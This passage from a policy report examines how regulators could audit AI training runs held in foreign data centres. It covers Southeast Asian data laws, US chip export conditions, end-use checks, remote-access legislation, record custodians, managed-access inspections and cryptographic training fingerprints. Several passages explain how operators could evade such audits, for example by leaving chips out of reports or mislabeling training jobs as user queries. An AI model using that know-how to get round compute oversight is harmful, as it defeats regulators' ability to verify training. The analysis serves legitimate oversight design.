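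If a Californian developer rents a cluster in Hanoi, the job logs in its account arguably belong to the developer, and Article 7 would not cover them. It would cover the chip telemetry and power readings that the Vietnamese operator collects for itself. Under the law, however, the data owner is whoever has the right to decide how the data are used, so Article 7 might not cover the telemetry either if the rental contract gave the developer ownership of it. The article would also seem to cover a Vietnamese developer's logs on a server in Singapore.

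Article 7 names no agency and sets no deadline, although the Ministry of Public Security leads on most data matters. It contains no penalty of its own and doesn't expressly forbid operators to answer a foreign agency before a decision is made, but few operators would want to risk doing so when the ministry supervises them. As in China, it is also unclear which foreign regulators count as law-enforcement agencies.

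If a compute report were late, Vietnamese officials would need a power other than Article 18 of the Data Law to collect the records for a foreign regulator. Article 18 obliges companies to give officials data without the data subjects' consent, but only during a state of emergency, a threat to national security or a disaster, or to prevent riots and terrorism.

### Which training records count as important

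Vietnam restricts transfers of two classes of data, important and core. Important data, a class that China also has, could affect matters such as defense, the economy or public safety. Core data are important data that would affect such matters directly. The Prime Minister's list contains 43 types of important data, 26 of which are also core data, according to Việt Nam News' *Government issues list of data sets requiring protection* (2025).

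Several entries could apply to a data center, including cybersecurity infrastructure, national energy strategies, and scientific and technological work outside defense. The broadest entry is non-public information about organizations, which appears in both classes at different levels of sensitivity. Read literally, it covers almost every training record, because a company's job logs are non-public information about that company.

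The government probably did not intend anything so broad. The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 165/2025/ND-CP detail the Law on Data* (2025) defines important data by the danger that unauthorized collection or use could cause. A plan of the grid connections for several large sites might meet that test, but a cluster's average utilization in May is unlikely to. A March 2025 draft included numerical thresholds, which would have made important data easier to identify, but the final list dropped them, according to MLex's *Vietnam publishes official list of core, important data* (2025).

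Private data owners classify their own data, so an operator can call its logs important to refuse an auditor, or call them ordinary to cooperate, at the risk that the ministry later disagrees. A Chinese operator has more certainty, because it can wait for a regulator to classify the data.

### The transfer assessment

A Vietnamese operator must assess the risks of sending important data abroad and file a dossier with the Ministry of Public Security at least 15 days before the transfer, but it does not need approval. For core data, it must wait for a satisfactory result, which the ministry should give within 10 days of receiving a complete dossier, or 15 days in a complex case. The Ministry of National Defence handles military data. These periods are shorter than the 45 working days in China's security assessment, although officials decide when a dossier is complete.

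Vietnam's rules can apply even when the data stays in the country, because the Data Law's definition of a cross-border transfer includes a transfer by a Vietnamese organization to a foreign organization or person. The same rules therefore apply whether a foreign auditor collects a copy of important logs in Hanoi or receives them by email.

Transfers necessary to conclude or perform a contract get easier treatment. The operator can send the data first and file its assessment within 15 days. The decree's examples include shipping, payments and hotel accounts. Telemetry that a customer has paid for as part of a cluster rental seems to qualify. A clause promising the logs to a foreign regulator's auditor is less certain to qualify, because the ministry could say that the audit is unrelated to running the cluster.

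The same list of exemptions includes transfers "to perform duties and obligations as prescribed by laws", in an item that otherwise concerns emergencies. It does not specify whose laws. The American judge in *Cadence v. Syntronic* read a similar exception in Chinese law as covering his own order, but a Vietnamese official is unlikely to read this exemption as covering a foreign court's order.

The table shows the steps for records held by a Vietnamese operator.

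| Recipient | Ordinary data | Important data | Core data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer abroad, where the rental contract requires the transfer | No transfer assessment | Assessment filed within 15 days after the transfer | Same as for important data |
| Private auditor outside the contract | No transfer assessment | Dossier filed 15 days before the transfer | Satisfactory assessment before the transfer |
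| Foreign law-enforcement or justice agency | Vietnamese agencies decide on data belonging to Vietnamese organizations | Their decision, and a dossier | Their decision, and a satisfactory assessment |

An operator normally makes one assessment for its whole period of operation, but must update it if the purpose, scope or type of transfer changes. Adding an auditor halfway through a run would probably count. The agreement with the recipient must also set the conditions for passing the data to third parties, so a developer that expects to show its logs to California should include that from the start. The two ministries can stop transfers if someone uses the data against Vietnam's interests or if the operator has broken the rules.

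One part of the decree helps auditors by requiring anyone who controls core or important data to log all processing of it and keep the logs for at least six months. If a developer trained on a dataset that Vietnam classes as important, the log should show when the job ran and which data it used, though it need not show chip utilization.

### Vietnam's localization, privacy and secrecy rules

Decree 53 of 2022, which implemented Vietnam's 2018 Cybersecurity Law, required Vietnamese companies to store certain data about their users in the country and let the Ministry of Public Security impose the same duty on some foreign companies. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Cybersecurity* (2025) replaced the 2018 law on 1 July 2026 and kept localization for foreign service providers, according to MLex's *Vietnam passes revised cybersecurity law, retains data localization rules* (2025). New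 decrees of 19 August 2026 contain the detailed requirements, as Mondaq's *Vietnam's Cybersecurity Reset* explains. An operator should therefore check the 2026 decrees before citing Decree 53 to an auditor.

These rules were written for online services and their users. A training cluster has few users besides the developer's engineers, so the rules would hardly hinder an audit.

One of the new decrees requires companies that provide internet services in Vietnam to keep system logs for at least 12 months, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam issues new cybersecurity rules for domestic, foreign businesses* (2026). The logs must include account information, login and logout times and IP addresses. Companies must generally give user information to the Ministry of Public Security within 24 hours of a valid request, or within three hours in an emergency. If the decree covers a company that rents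 out a cluster, Vietnamese police could quickly learn who had access to it. A foreign auditor has no right to demand the same information. Login times would also show only roughly how long a training run lasted, since a job can continue for weeks after the engineer logs out.

Names in access logs also fall under the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Personal Data Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026. A company must file an assessment within 60 days of first transferring personal data abroad but does not need prior approval, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026). The fine for breaking the transfer rules can reach 5% of the previous year's revenue, as Mondaq's *Vietnam Issues Cybersecurity And Personal Data Protection Sanctions Decree* reports. Replacing the names with codes would again remove much of that risk.

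The state-secrets law is a separate and firmer obstacle. It bars the unapproved disclosure of information the state has classified, and Decree 165 excludes such information from the core and important classes. A satisfactory transfer assessment would therefore not authorize its disclosure.

### Indonesia's division between public and private operators

Indonesia relaxed its localization rules in 2019, when Government Regulation 71 replaced a 2012 regulation, according to ABNR's *Indonesia Issues Important New Regulation on Electronic (Network and Information) Systems*. Public operators must still keep their systems and data in Indonesia unless the technology they need is unavailable there. Private operators may manage, process and store data abroad, according to PwC's *Digital Trust NewsFlash* (2019).

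According to Global Compliance News (2019), the private category covers every operator other than government institutions. The public category also includes institutions that the government appoints to run systems on its behalf, so a cloud company could fall into both. Its logs from a ministry's training run would have to stay in Indonesia, while those from a private developer's run in the same data centre could go to an auditor in Brussels.

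A private operator that stores data abroad must still let Indonesian authorities supervise it, even if the only copy of a training log is in Singapore. The Ministry of Communication and Informatics' *Regulation of the Minister of Communication and Informatics Number 5 of 2020* (2020) requires private operators to give ministries and law-enforcement bodies access to systems and data for supervision and criminal investigations, generally within five days of a request. Foreign authorities get no equivalent right, but if they can persuade an Indonesian ministry that it has its own reason to examine a training run, the ministry can use the regulation to get the records quickly.

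Regulation 71 also requires operators to keep an audit trail of system activity for purposes that include supervision, law enforcement and settling disputes. A job scheduler's log of who started which task, and when, fits this description fairly well. Minute-by-minute readings of each chip's utilization do not obviously belong in an audit trail, and the rule sets no single retention period that would guarantee they are kept until an audit. Indonesia thus requires more records than Malaysia, but perhaps not enough to prove chip utilization, the figure that is hardest to establish from outside.

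No later regulation appears to have restored a general localization duty for private operators. The Personal Data Protection Law of 2022 lets them send personal data abroad if the destination offers comparable protection, if binding safeguards are in place, or if the person consents.

In a July 2025 joint statement on a trade agreement, Indonesia promised to recognize the United States as providing adequate protection for personal data. Malaysia made a more general commitment on cross-border business data in its trade agreement with Washington that October. These commitments would make it easier to send an access log to an American developer. They would not require anyone to keep the log or send it, because the negotiators wanted to remove barriers for companies that wish to move data.

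### Malaysia's data rules and its chip permit

Malaysia restricts the export of company records mainly through the Personal Data Protection Act 2010, which covers personal data in commercial transactions. Since an amendment took effect in April 2025, a company may send such data to any country with a substantially similar law or an adequate level of protection. It may also rely on one of several exceptions, including consent and transfers for legal proceedings. The exception for legal proceedings permits disclosure without requiring it, but it is unusually helpful to foreign litigants because the European and Chinese laws discussed earlier put extra conditions on such transfers.

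Chip counts, telemetry and power readings are not normally personal data, so a private operator can send them abroad unless a contract, a duty of confidence or official secrecy prevents it. Confidentiality clauses in the rental contract are likely to matter most, but the customer they protect can waive them.

In July 2025 Malaysia introduced a chip control that might look like a source of evidence. The trade ministry announced that all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin now need a permit, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead if they know or reasonably suspect that someone will misuse an item.

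The directive's legal basis is narrower than the announcement. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) describes a directive aimed at chips that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains that the directive rests on a catch-all power over unlisted goods, which applies when the goods are known or reasonably believed to be for such a use. An exporter with an ordinary commercial buyer could question whether the directive applies to it, but shipping the chips without asking the ministry would be rash.

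Even on the widest reading, the permit covers only chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it. A chip that arrives in Johor and stays there needs no permit, whoever rents it. Permit files could help an auditor show that some of a cluster's chips had moved elsewhere, but they don't record how the remaining chips were used.

### Sixty hard drives and 300 servers

The Wall Street Journal described one such rental in June 2025. Three months earlier, four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in their suitcases. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training an AI model. Some retellings gave 80 terabytes per drive, or 4.8 petabytes in all, which seems implausible given the capacity of hard drives sold at the time. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center, where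 they were to build the model and then take it back to China. The employer had first rented through a Singapore subsidiary and later set up a Malaysian company, reportedly at the data center's request.

This is one newspaper's account of one unnamed company, so it cannot show how common the practice is. It is consistent with the report that Moonshot prefers overseas providers. It also shows that an authority watching network traffic could miss the transfer of training data at the start of an offshore run and of the finished model at the end, since both can be carried in a suitcase.

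The run may have been too small to reach the European or American thresholds. If each server held eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common arrangement, the cluster had 2,400 chips, each rated at about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit training. In 30 days it could perform at most 6.2×10^24 operations, below the European threshold of 10^25. At 50% utilization it would need about 97 days to reach that threshold and more than two and a half years to reach the American threshold of 10^26. Newer chips would shorten these times considerably.

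Even if an authority had wanted the logs, neither the Chinese company nor the data center would have had to supply its records. The company could have supplied its own training logs without breaking any Malaysian data rule, after removing personal details. If its engineers had carried the only copy home to China, Article 36 of China's Data Security Law would have applied to that copy. The data center could have supplied its telemetry with the customer's consent.

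Malaysian investigators could have demanded records if they suspected an offence under Malaysian law, and the trade ministry said in June 2025 that it was checking whether anyone had committed one. American prosecutors could have used their criminal assistance treaty with Malaysia, but they too would have needed to suspect a crime. US export rules at the time did not generally forbid a Chinese company to rent chips abroad. The licensing rule of November 2026 gives prosecutors more grounds for a request, as would the bills in Congress on remote access to chips. The European Commission could have written to the developer if the developer sold the model in Europe, but a developer with only Chinese customers could have ignored the letter.

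### Records that nobody has to keep

In the hard-drive case, several parties could lawfully have handed over the logs, but none had a standing duty to do so. A Malaysian operator or a private Indonesian operator that refuses an auditor usually cannot blame local law. An operator in Vietnam sometimes can, if its records count as core data or if a foreign law-enforcement agency has asked for data that belong to a Vietnamese company.

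The lack of a duty to keep records can be worse for an auditor than a law against exporting them. OVHcloud preserved the disputed data when it cited French law, so the Canadian police could keep arguing over them for more than two years. If a Malaysian data center overwrites its telemetry every month, the older records no longer exist, and an American court could hardly hold the loss against the data center if nobody had told it about a dispute.

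Some records survive because tax and company law require them. Malaysian companies must keep accounting records for seven years, which should preserve the rental invoices and electricity bills. If the cluster is small, these can be enough to show that a run stayed below the threshold. An invoice for 300 servers over one month would show that the run in the example used fewer than 10^25 operations in 16-bit training, whatever the utilization. If the invoice covered three months, the run would pass the threshold at a utilization of about 54%, and only the telemetry or the developer's training logs could show whether it did.

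The easiest way to fill the gap is a contract in which the developer requires the data center to keep its telemetry for a fixed period and release it to a named auditor. In Malaysia and Indonesia, such a clause would normally be enough for a private run without personal data. In Vietnam, it might also bring the transfer under the exemption for contracts. But the parties must agree to the clause before the run starts, and the customers an authority most wants to check have the least reason to ask for it. The Chinese company in the hard-drive case, for example, is unlikely to have paid a data center to collect evidence about its own run. Data centers have no reason to insist on the clause either, unless someone makes it a condition of getting the chips.

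## Audit access written into chip export approvals

A government that supplies advanced chips can demand access to records as a condition of delivery. The operator agrees to reports and inspections before any training begins, while it still needs the chips. If the host government wants the data center enough, it can also promise that its laws will not block access. Nuctech, OVHcloud and the Chinese banks had not agreed to such access in advance, and their governments objected when a foreign authority asked for the records.

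The United States is best placed to set these conditions because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of Nvidia's chips. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) report that members of their working group thought the idea "quite doable" for overseas data centers. An approval could restrict the chips to screened users and approved locations and require "auditable compliance".

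A licence condition binds the companies that accept it, but it cannot override a host state's criminal law. An operator in France or China could still commit an offence by complying with the condition. The reports go to BIS, so the European Commission or California's attorney general would see them only if the condition named those authorities as recipients or the US government chose to share the reports.

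BIS also can impose an audit condition only on an export that needs a licence. The law firm Covington explained in July 2026 that countries outside three restricted groups could generally receive advanced chips without a licence. Malaysia is outside those groups, so a Malaysian operator with no Chinese parent could usually buy chips without promising anything about logs. A worldwide licence requirement from January 2025 was still in the regulations, but BIS had told its officers not to enforce it. In principle, BIS could extend audit conditions to Malaysia by enforcing that requirement.

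### The unpublished terms for G42 and Humain

In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 GB300-equivalent chips each to G42 and Humain, on condition that the companies meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It said BIS would monitor compliance but did not publish the requirements. In January 2026, the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urged the department to publish them, mainly to give investors certainty. The institute expected public standards to cover site security, cybersecurity and leaks of technology to restricted countries, but did not mention training logs.

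Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether "reporting" means a chip count, a customer list or a log of every job. Officials who worry about chips reaching China would probably ask for the first two. A developer that rents the chips has not agreed to terms it has never seen, so secrecy also weakens the consent. If the terms include job logs, the operator would need its customers' permission in the rental contract, because Emirati criminal law protects secrets that employees learn at work.

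The gap will matter more as the sites grow. The Middle East Institute estimates that a one-gigawatt data center needs roughly 500,000 chips. If those were GB300s running at 50% utilization, they could perform 10^26 operations of 16-bit training in less than two days. A quarterly chip count would reveal very little about what such a site had trained.

### The UAE rule of July 2026

Eight months after the approvals, BIS removed the licence requirement for G42. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains the rule, which took effect on 10 July. It moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose members qualify for some of the most generous exceptions to export licensing. Three kinds of recipient in the UAE can now get advanced chips without a licence:

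| Recipient | Limits |
|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies | Excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Covers chips but not the wider exception for military and other sensitive goods; expires on 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | No expiry date |

Other companies in the UAE still need a licence or a place on the list. The Commerce Secretary consults the Secretary of State and the national security adviser on each request to join the list, and decides within 30 days. BIS could ask an applicant for audit access at that point, but the rule does not require BIS to do so.

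The rule creates no new duty to report how the chips are used, keep training logs or admit an auditor. It does not mention the November 2025 requirements. Those presumably still apply to chips that G42 received under the earlier licences, but the rule does not extend them to chips that G42 buys without a licence. The two governments may have agreed on further terms privately, since the rule refers to a cooperation framework of May 2025.

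Chips for a company headquartered in China still need a licence. According to Covington, a licence is also required if the exporter has reason to know that the chips will train a model for such a company, and that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Exporters must still keep their records for five years, and BIS still has an export control officer in the UAE. An auditor could use these records and the officer's visits to establish how many chips there are, but not how much they are used.

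The ownership deadline may be more useful to an auditor than any of these controls. G42 and Core42 must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again for approval. (*BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, by Egan, Leiter and colleagues, gives the date as 10 April, which does not match the rule.) The rule does not specify whether incorporating in the United States would be enough or whether the owners or headquarters would have to change. If the operator of an Abu Dhabi cluster became an American company, an American court would have jurisdiction over it and could order it to produce the logs it controlled. If the operator stayed Emirati, BIS could demand access to the logs when the operator reapplied.

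Until then, BIS can take a company off the approved list or refuse it the next generation of chips. Both threats are blunter than withholding a licence, which let BIS hold back one shipment until an overdue report arrived. Now BIS would have to change a published rule to act against a company that Washington has just declared trustworthy, and the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep running. BIS has more leverage over Humain, because the July rule did not exempt Saudi buyers from licensing.

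Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, criticized G42's licence-free access in a letter because of reported concerns about diversion to China (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Warren often opposes the administration, but the rule does give BIS fewer occasions to ask questions.

### End-use checks and China's Ministry of Commerce

An end-use check is a visit by export-control officers to confirm that exported goods are in the declared place and put to the declared use. BIS does some checks before granting a licence and others after shipment. In China, the Ministry of Commerce has to arrange them. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, said the ministry routinely "constrained" the checks and sometimes allowed only half a day (Export Compliance Daily, 2022). A BIS official later told the Senate that, by October 2022, the Chinese government had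 not allowed a check for more than two years (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change*, 2024).

That month BIS introduced two 60-day deadlines (Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, 2022). If a host government's inaction prevents a check for 60 days after the request, BIS puts the company on its Unverified List. Exporters cannot use licence exceptions for a listed company and must get a written statement from it before sending goods that need no licence. If the government still does not cooperate, a second 60-day process can move the company to the Entity List, which imposes licence requirements and is much more damaging.

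The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged in *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) that a company may be listed for circumstances "outside of its own control". Like the trading ban on Chinese companies in New York, the policy penalizes companies for their government's refusal and gives them a reason to lobby that government. On the day it issued the revisions, BIS added 31 Chinese organizations to the list, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory.

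The ministry soon began scheduling visits. BIS removed 26 Chinese parties from the list on 16 December 2022 after successful checks, and another 27 in August 2023, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *BIS Clears Verification Backlog, Credits Policy Change*. BIS completed more than 130 checks in China in the first year. Matthew Axelrod, then its head of enforcement, credited the threat of listing with getting the checks "unstuck" (The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024)).

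The end of China's pandemic lockdowns also helped, as Axelrod acknowledged. But Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, called the ministry "more forthcoming" on 6 December 2022 (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022)), the day before China announced its broad easing of pandemic rules. The threat therefore probably explains much of the change.

Few shipments get a check even when China cooperates. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 174 post-shipment checks for China and Hong Kong in the 2024 fiscal year, about one for every 10,000 exports. That was down from 238 the year before but up from 62 in 2022. Of the 642 checks over five years, 99 were still open in BIS's system at the time of the audit, including 23 that officers had never carried out. BIS managers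 learned of this backlog from the audit. Another 13 checks had unsatisfactory results, but staff had not put the Chinese parties on an internal watch list.

At a congressional hearing, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said that BIS had only 11 export control officers overseas, according to New Kerala (2026). Given that figure and the backlog, BIS would probably need many more people, with different skills, to review training logs as well.

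The threat of being added to the Entity List, which worked in 2022, may also be weaker now. Warren noted in a letter in late July 2026 that BIS had added no entities to the list since 9 October 2025, compared with 465 in 2023. A host government that expects no listings has less reason to arrange a visit.

### Conditions for H200 sales to China

In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, and began to consider them case by case. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out what the exporter must certify. Some conditions protect American supply. For example, the total computing performance of a chip model's exports to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received in the same model. The others concern the chips and their users:

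- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the United States.
- The Chinese recipient must screen its customers, and the exporter must describe the recipient's physical security to BIS.
- The exporter must list expected cloud customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- A recipient that rents out the chips may not transfer model weights trained on them to users missing from the licence, unless BIS agrees.

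The last condition comes closest to a compute audit because it applies to the model instead of the chip. But BIS could hardly enforce it without job logs, since it cannot tell from a file of weights which machines produced them. The rule does not require the recipient to keep those logs or let an auditor in. BIS may confirm the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", but a visit would again depend on the Ministry of Commerce.

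Chinese law could also complicate the application to BIS. Article 36 of the Data Security Law requires Chinese government approval before data stored in China is given to a foreign law-enforcement body. A customer list stored in China is covered, and BIS appears to be a law-enforcement body because it investigates and penalizes export violations. A Chinese operator might therefore need approval to give Nvidia the list for a BIS application.

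Tang and Tran consider it structurally very difficult to verify how chips are used inside China. A buyer can move the chips after import or act for a hidden owner, and the same company may serve civilian and military customers. They also warn that tighter conditions can raise Chinese fears of spying and encourage companies to switch to domestic chips such as Huawei's, which come without American licence conditions.

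The conditions have had little testing so far. Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by 24 February 2026 (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler confirmed "very few shipments" (FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026)). Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy could eventually allow just under a million chips. An H200 performs about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit training, so roughly 77,000 H200s at 50% utilization would perform 10^26 operations in a month.

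### What these checks prove about a training run

Export officials want to know whether the right customer still has the chips, while a compute auditor needs to know what they were used for. The table shows how far the existing checks help the auditor.

| Check or condition | What it can establish | What a compute audit still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test before export | The chip's rated speed | The number format of the training job |
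| Visit after shipment | The chips present on that day | Utilization and hours of work |
| Customer screening | Who was allowed to use the cluster | Which customer ran which job |
| Limits on moving weights | What the operator promised about finished models | Logs that link a model to the chips |

If an officer counted all 35,000 chips in the example cluster at the start and end of a month, the count would support only the earlier ceiling of 2.3×10^26 operations for 16-bit training. The officer could not tell from the count how many operations were used to train any one model.

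BIS could extend its visits to cover training job logs without creating a new kind of inspection. Under the 2022 rule, it can put a company on the Unverified List if the company cannot produce the goods or sufficient documents to confirm what happened to them. If a licence limited the chips to certain training jobs, BIS could plausibly treat job logs as part of that documentation. No public account describes it doing so.

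### The Remote Access Security Act

A developer that rents chips over the internet can avoid most export controls, because no chip crosses a border when it logs in. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that cloud companies have worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that supplying computing power is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control such access. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*). As of 30 July, a companion bill was still waiting for a Senate vote, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). An earlier version, introduced in 2024, stalled in the Senate.

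The act would give BIS a power but leave the details to later regulations. Freshfields notes that it does not specify which chips, countries or licence requirements the controls should cover. The act itself would therefore not require anyone to keep training logs, inside or outside the host state, and no other pending bill is known to require it. BIS could make this a licence condition. A licence to use a cluster would suit an audit better than a licence to ship chips, because the applicant could state the size, dates and purpose of a run. Cloud providers already measure usage for billing, so they would have some of the records.

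The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a "foreign person" using a network connection from somewhere other than where the chip is, which leaves two gaps. An American developer's offshore training run would usually fall outside the definition, even though California may want to audit that run. A run by engineers who travel to the data center might also fall outside it, as when the four engineers from Beijing carried their hard drives to Malaysia. Such engineers would need a licence only if they also used the cluster from elsewhere.

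### Copying records abroad as the run proceeds

An export condition could require the operator to copy its records to the developer's or regulator's home state during training. The cluster's scheduler would record each job's start time, end time, account and chips, and its monitoring system would record each chip's activity once a minute. Every hour, software would send both sets of records to a custodian abroad. The custodian would keep them for a fixed period, prevent the operator and developer from deleting them, and give an authority access only in circumstances the parties had agreed on.

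The volume of data is manageable. The example cluster's 1.5 billion monthly readings, at 16 bytes each, would fill 24 gigabytes, less than an ordinary laptop holds. Recording ten measurements per chip instead of one would take about 240 gigabytes before compression.

This arrangement avoids two problems that frustrated authorities in earlier cases. The operator cannot lose the evidence by overwriting its servers, and no engineer in the host state has to choose between a foreign court order and local law. If the operator cuts the connection, the custodian knows within hours. BIS could then withhold the next shipment during the run, instead of learning about the gap months later.

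The custodian still receives whatever the operator's software sends. An export control officer could visit to compare the number of chips in the building with the number reporting abroad. To hide an entire 16-bit run of 10^26 operations at 50% utilization, the operator would have to leave about 31,000 of its 35,000 chips out of the month's records, which even a rough count would expose. Mislabeled jobs would be much harder to detect, because the operator could report training as user queries without changing the number of chips.

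Whether the host state's law allows the copying depends largely on what the copies are for. The table assumes a private run with no government data, sensitive facility details or staff names.

| Host state | Copy for the developer's own use abroad | Copy for a foreign authority |
|---|---|---|
| China | Usually allowed for utilization logs | Forbidden without approval under Article 36; a Decree 835 finding could also bar it |
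| France | Allowed as an ordinary business transfer | Forbidden outside treaty channels if it is evidence for foreign proceedings; unclear for routine supervision |
| Switzerland | Allowed if the owners of any trade secrets consent | Probably needs federal permission |
| Vietnam | Allowed for ordinary data | Vietnamese agencies decide if the data belong to a Vietnamese organization and the recipient is a law-enforcement or justice agency |
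| UAE, Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Malaysia | Generally allowed | Generally allowed with the customer's consent |

Localization rules would rarely prevent copying training records, since the originals can stay in the host country. For the Gulf states and Malaysia, the main task is getting audit access clauses into the export approval and the rental contract.

In France, an agreement between the two governments could allow routine audits of training records, which an operator's promise cannot. Law 68-678 and Article 32 of the EU Data Act both make exceptions for international agreements, so a chip agreement could qualify if it expressly covered training records. The existing treaties on lawsuits and crime do not provide for routine audits.

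China would have to approve the transfers in advance. Zhou and colleagues read Article 36 as requiring this approval even if the transfers are called ordinary business copies. The Ministry of Justice could also stop an approved transfer halfway through a run by declaring the foreign audit improper. The custodian would still have the records it had already received, but it might not dare to release them if it had staff or assets in China.

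## Checking a run without moving its records

An auditor can sometimes check a training run without taking its records out of the host state. Foreign inspectors can examine the records in the data center, a host-state agency can examine them and report a finding, or the developer can supply cryptographic evidence that reveals little besides the answer. The raw logs stay in the country in all three cases, but each method requires the requesting authority to trust different people or machines.

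### Foreign inspectors and managed access

An inspector checking the compute formula would count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the vendor's sales records, read the job logs and settings, and check whether the telemetry matches the power meter readings. The inspector's own software would do much of this on a computer in the building. The inspector could leave with only a few figures, such as the number of chips and the total operations behind the largest model. Floor plans, customer names and the logs would stay in the building.

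The operator needs assurance that the software copies nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, discusses a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides help to secure. The inspecting side supplies and runs the machines, so it can trust their results. The inspected side controls the space around them, keeps them off the internet, checks that nobody leaves with a storage device and limits how much data comes out. If the inspected side knows the tests in advance, it can also compare the output with what it expects.

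The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has rules for a similar problem. A member state that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection of a site in another member state. The inspected state must give the team access but may use "managed access" to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings to enter instead of entering them all. It must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has concealed is unrelated to the suspected violation.

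Some of the rules for chemical weapons inspections would suit a compute audit. Just as a laboratory test can be restricted to detecting listed chemicals, the auditor's software could report only whether a model passed 10^26 operations. Inspectors could pick racks or job logs at random instead of buildings. A chemical weapons inspector loses fairly little evidence when a site logs off its computers, but an auditor would lose most of the evidence about a training run, so an AI agreement would have to list the systems that stay on. The most useful rule may be the duty to offer another explanation when access is refused. An operator that refused to open a ministry's job logs would have to account for those chip-hours some other way, perhaps by showing that the ministry's chips lacked the fast network a large run needs.

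No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so managed access under the convention has not been tested in the hardest case. It also depends on a treaty, and no host state has accepted a comparable duty for AI. Without such a duty, viewing the logs on site may still be illegal. An operator in Guizhou that shows a log to a European official is arguably giving it to a foreign authority under Article 36 of the Data Security Law, even if the file never leaves the room. American inspectors could read audit papers in Hong Kong because Beijing had agreed. Permission is the main obstacle, since Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections of data centers could begin immediately.

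### A finding from a host-state agency

A government that will not admit foreign inspectors could send its own and report only their conclusion, for example that the largest run used between 4×10^25 and 5×10^25 operations. This would avoid much of the legal conflict. Article 36 restricts companies and individuals but leaves foreign requests to the competent Chinese authorities, who could presumably answer one themselves. A local agency may also have powers that a foreign regulator lacks. Indonesian ministries can demand access to a private operator's systems, whereas Vietnamese officials would more often need the operator's consent.

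The requesting authority has good reason to doubt a finding by the host country's inspectors. Under its 2009 audit rules, China also expected American regulators to rely on Chinese inspections, and the dispute lasted until China gave the Americans direct access. The host government may own the operator, as Saudi Arabia owns Humain. It may also want foreign developers to keep renting chips in the country, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

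The finding would be more credible if the requesting authority chose which dates and jobs the agency examined, and if the agency published its method and let foreign experts repeat some of the calculations. The EU and the United States accept many of each other's inspections of medicine factories, but only after assessing each other's inspectorates, and each can still inspect a factory itself. An AI regulator could similarly assess a host-state agency once and then rely on it for many runs.

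The agency's government should also have something to lose if a finding is false. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency that would monitor national AI regulators, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear programs. Countries without a certified regulatory system could not import advanced chips. That would give a host state a strong reason to keep its inspectors honest, though Belfield thinks building such institutions may take years or decades.

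No AI safety or security institute is publicly known to have an agreement to inspect training runs for a foreign authority. An international network links several of these institutes, but Belfield describes their main task as evaluating models, which does not require access to a cluster's logs. His list of the network's members includes France and Singapore but not Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Malaysia, Indonesia or Vietnam. An institute that cannot compel companies to produce records, such as Britain's, would also need the operator's consent.

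### Fingerprints made during training

Cryptographic evidence reduces the need to trust the host state. The approach goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes that chips occasionally save part of the model they are training and record a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the saved part. The developer would keep a transcript of the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would later sample some chips, read the fingerprints and check that the training described in the transcript would produce them.

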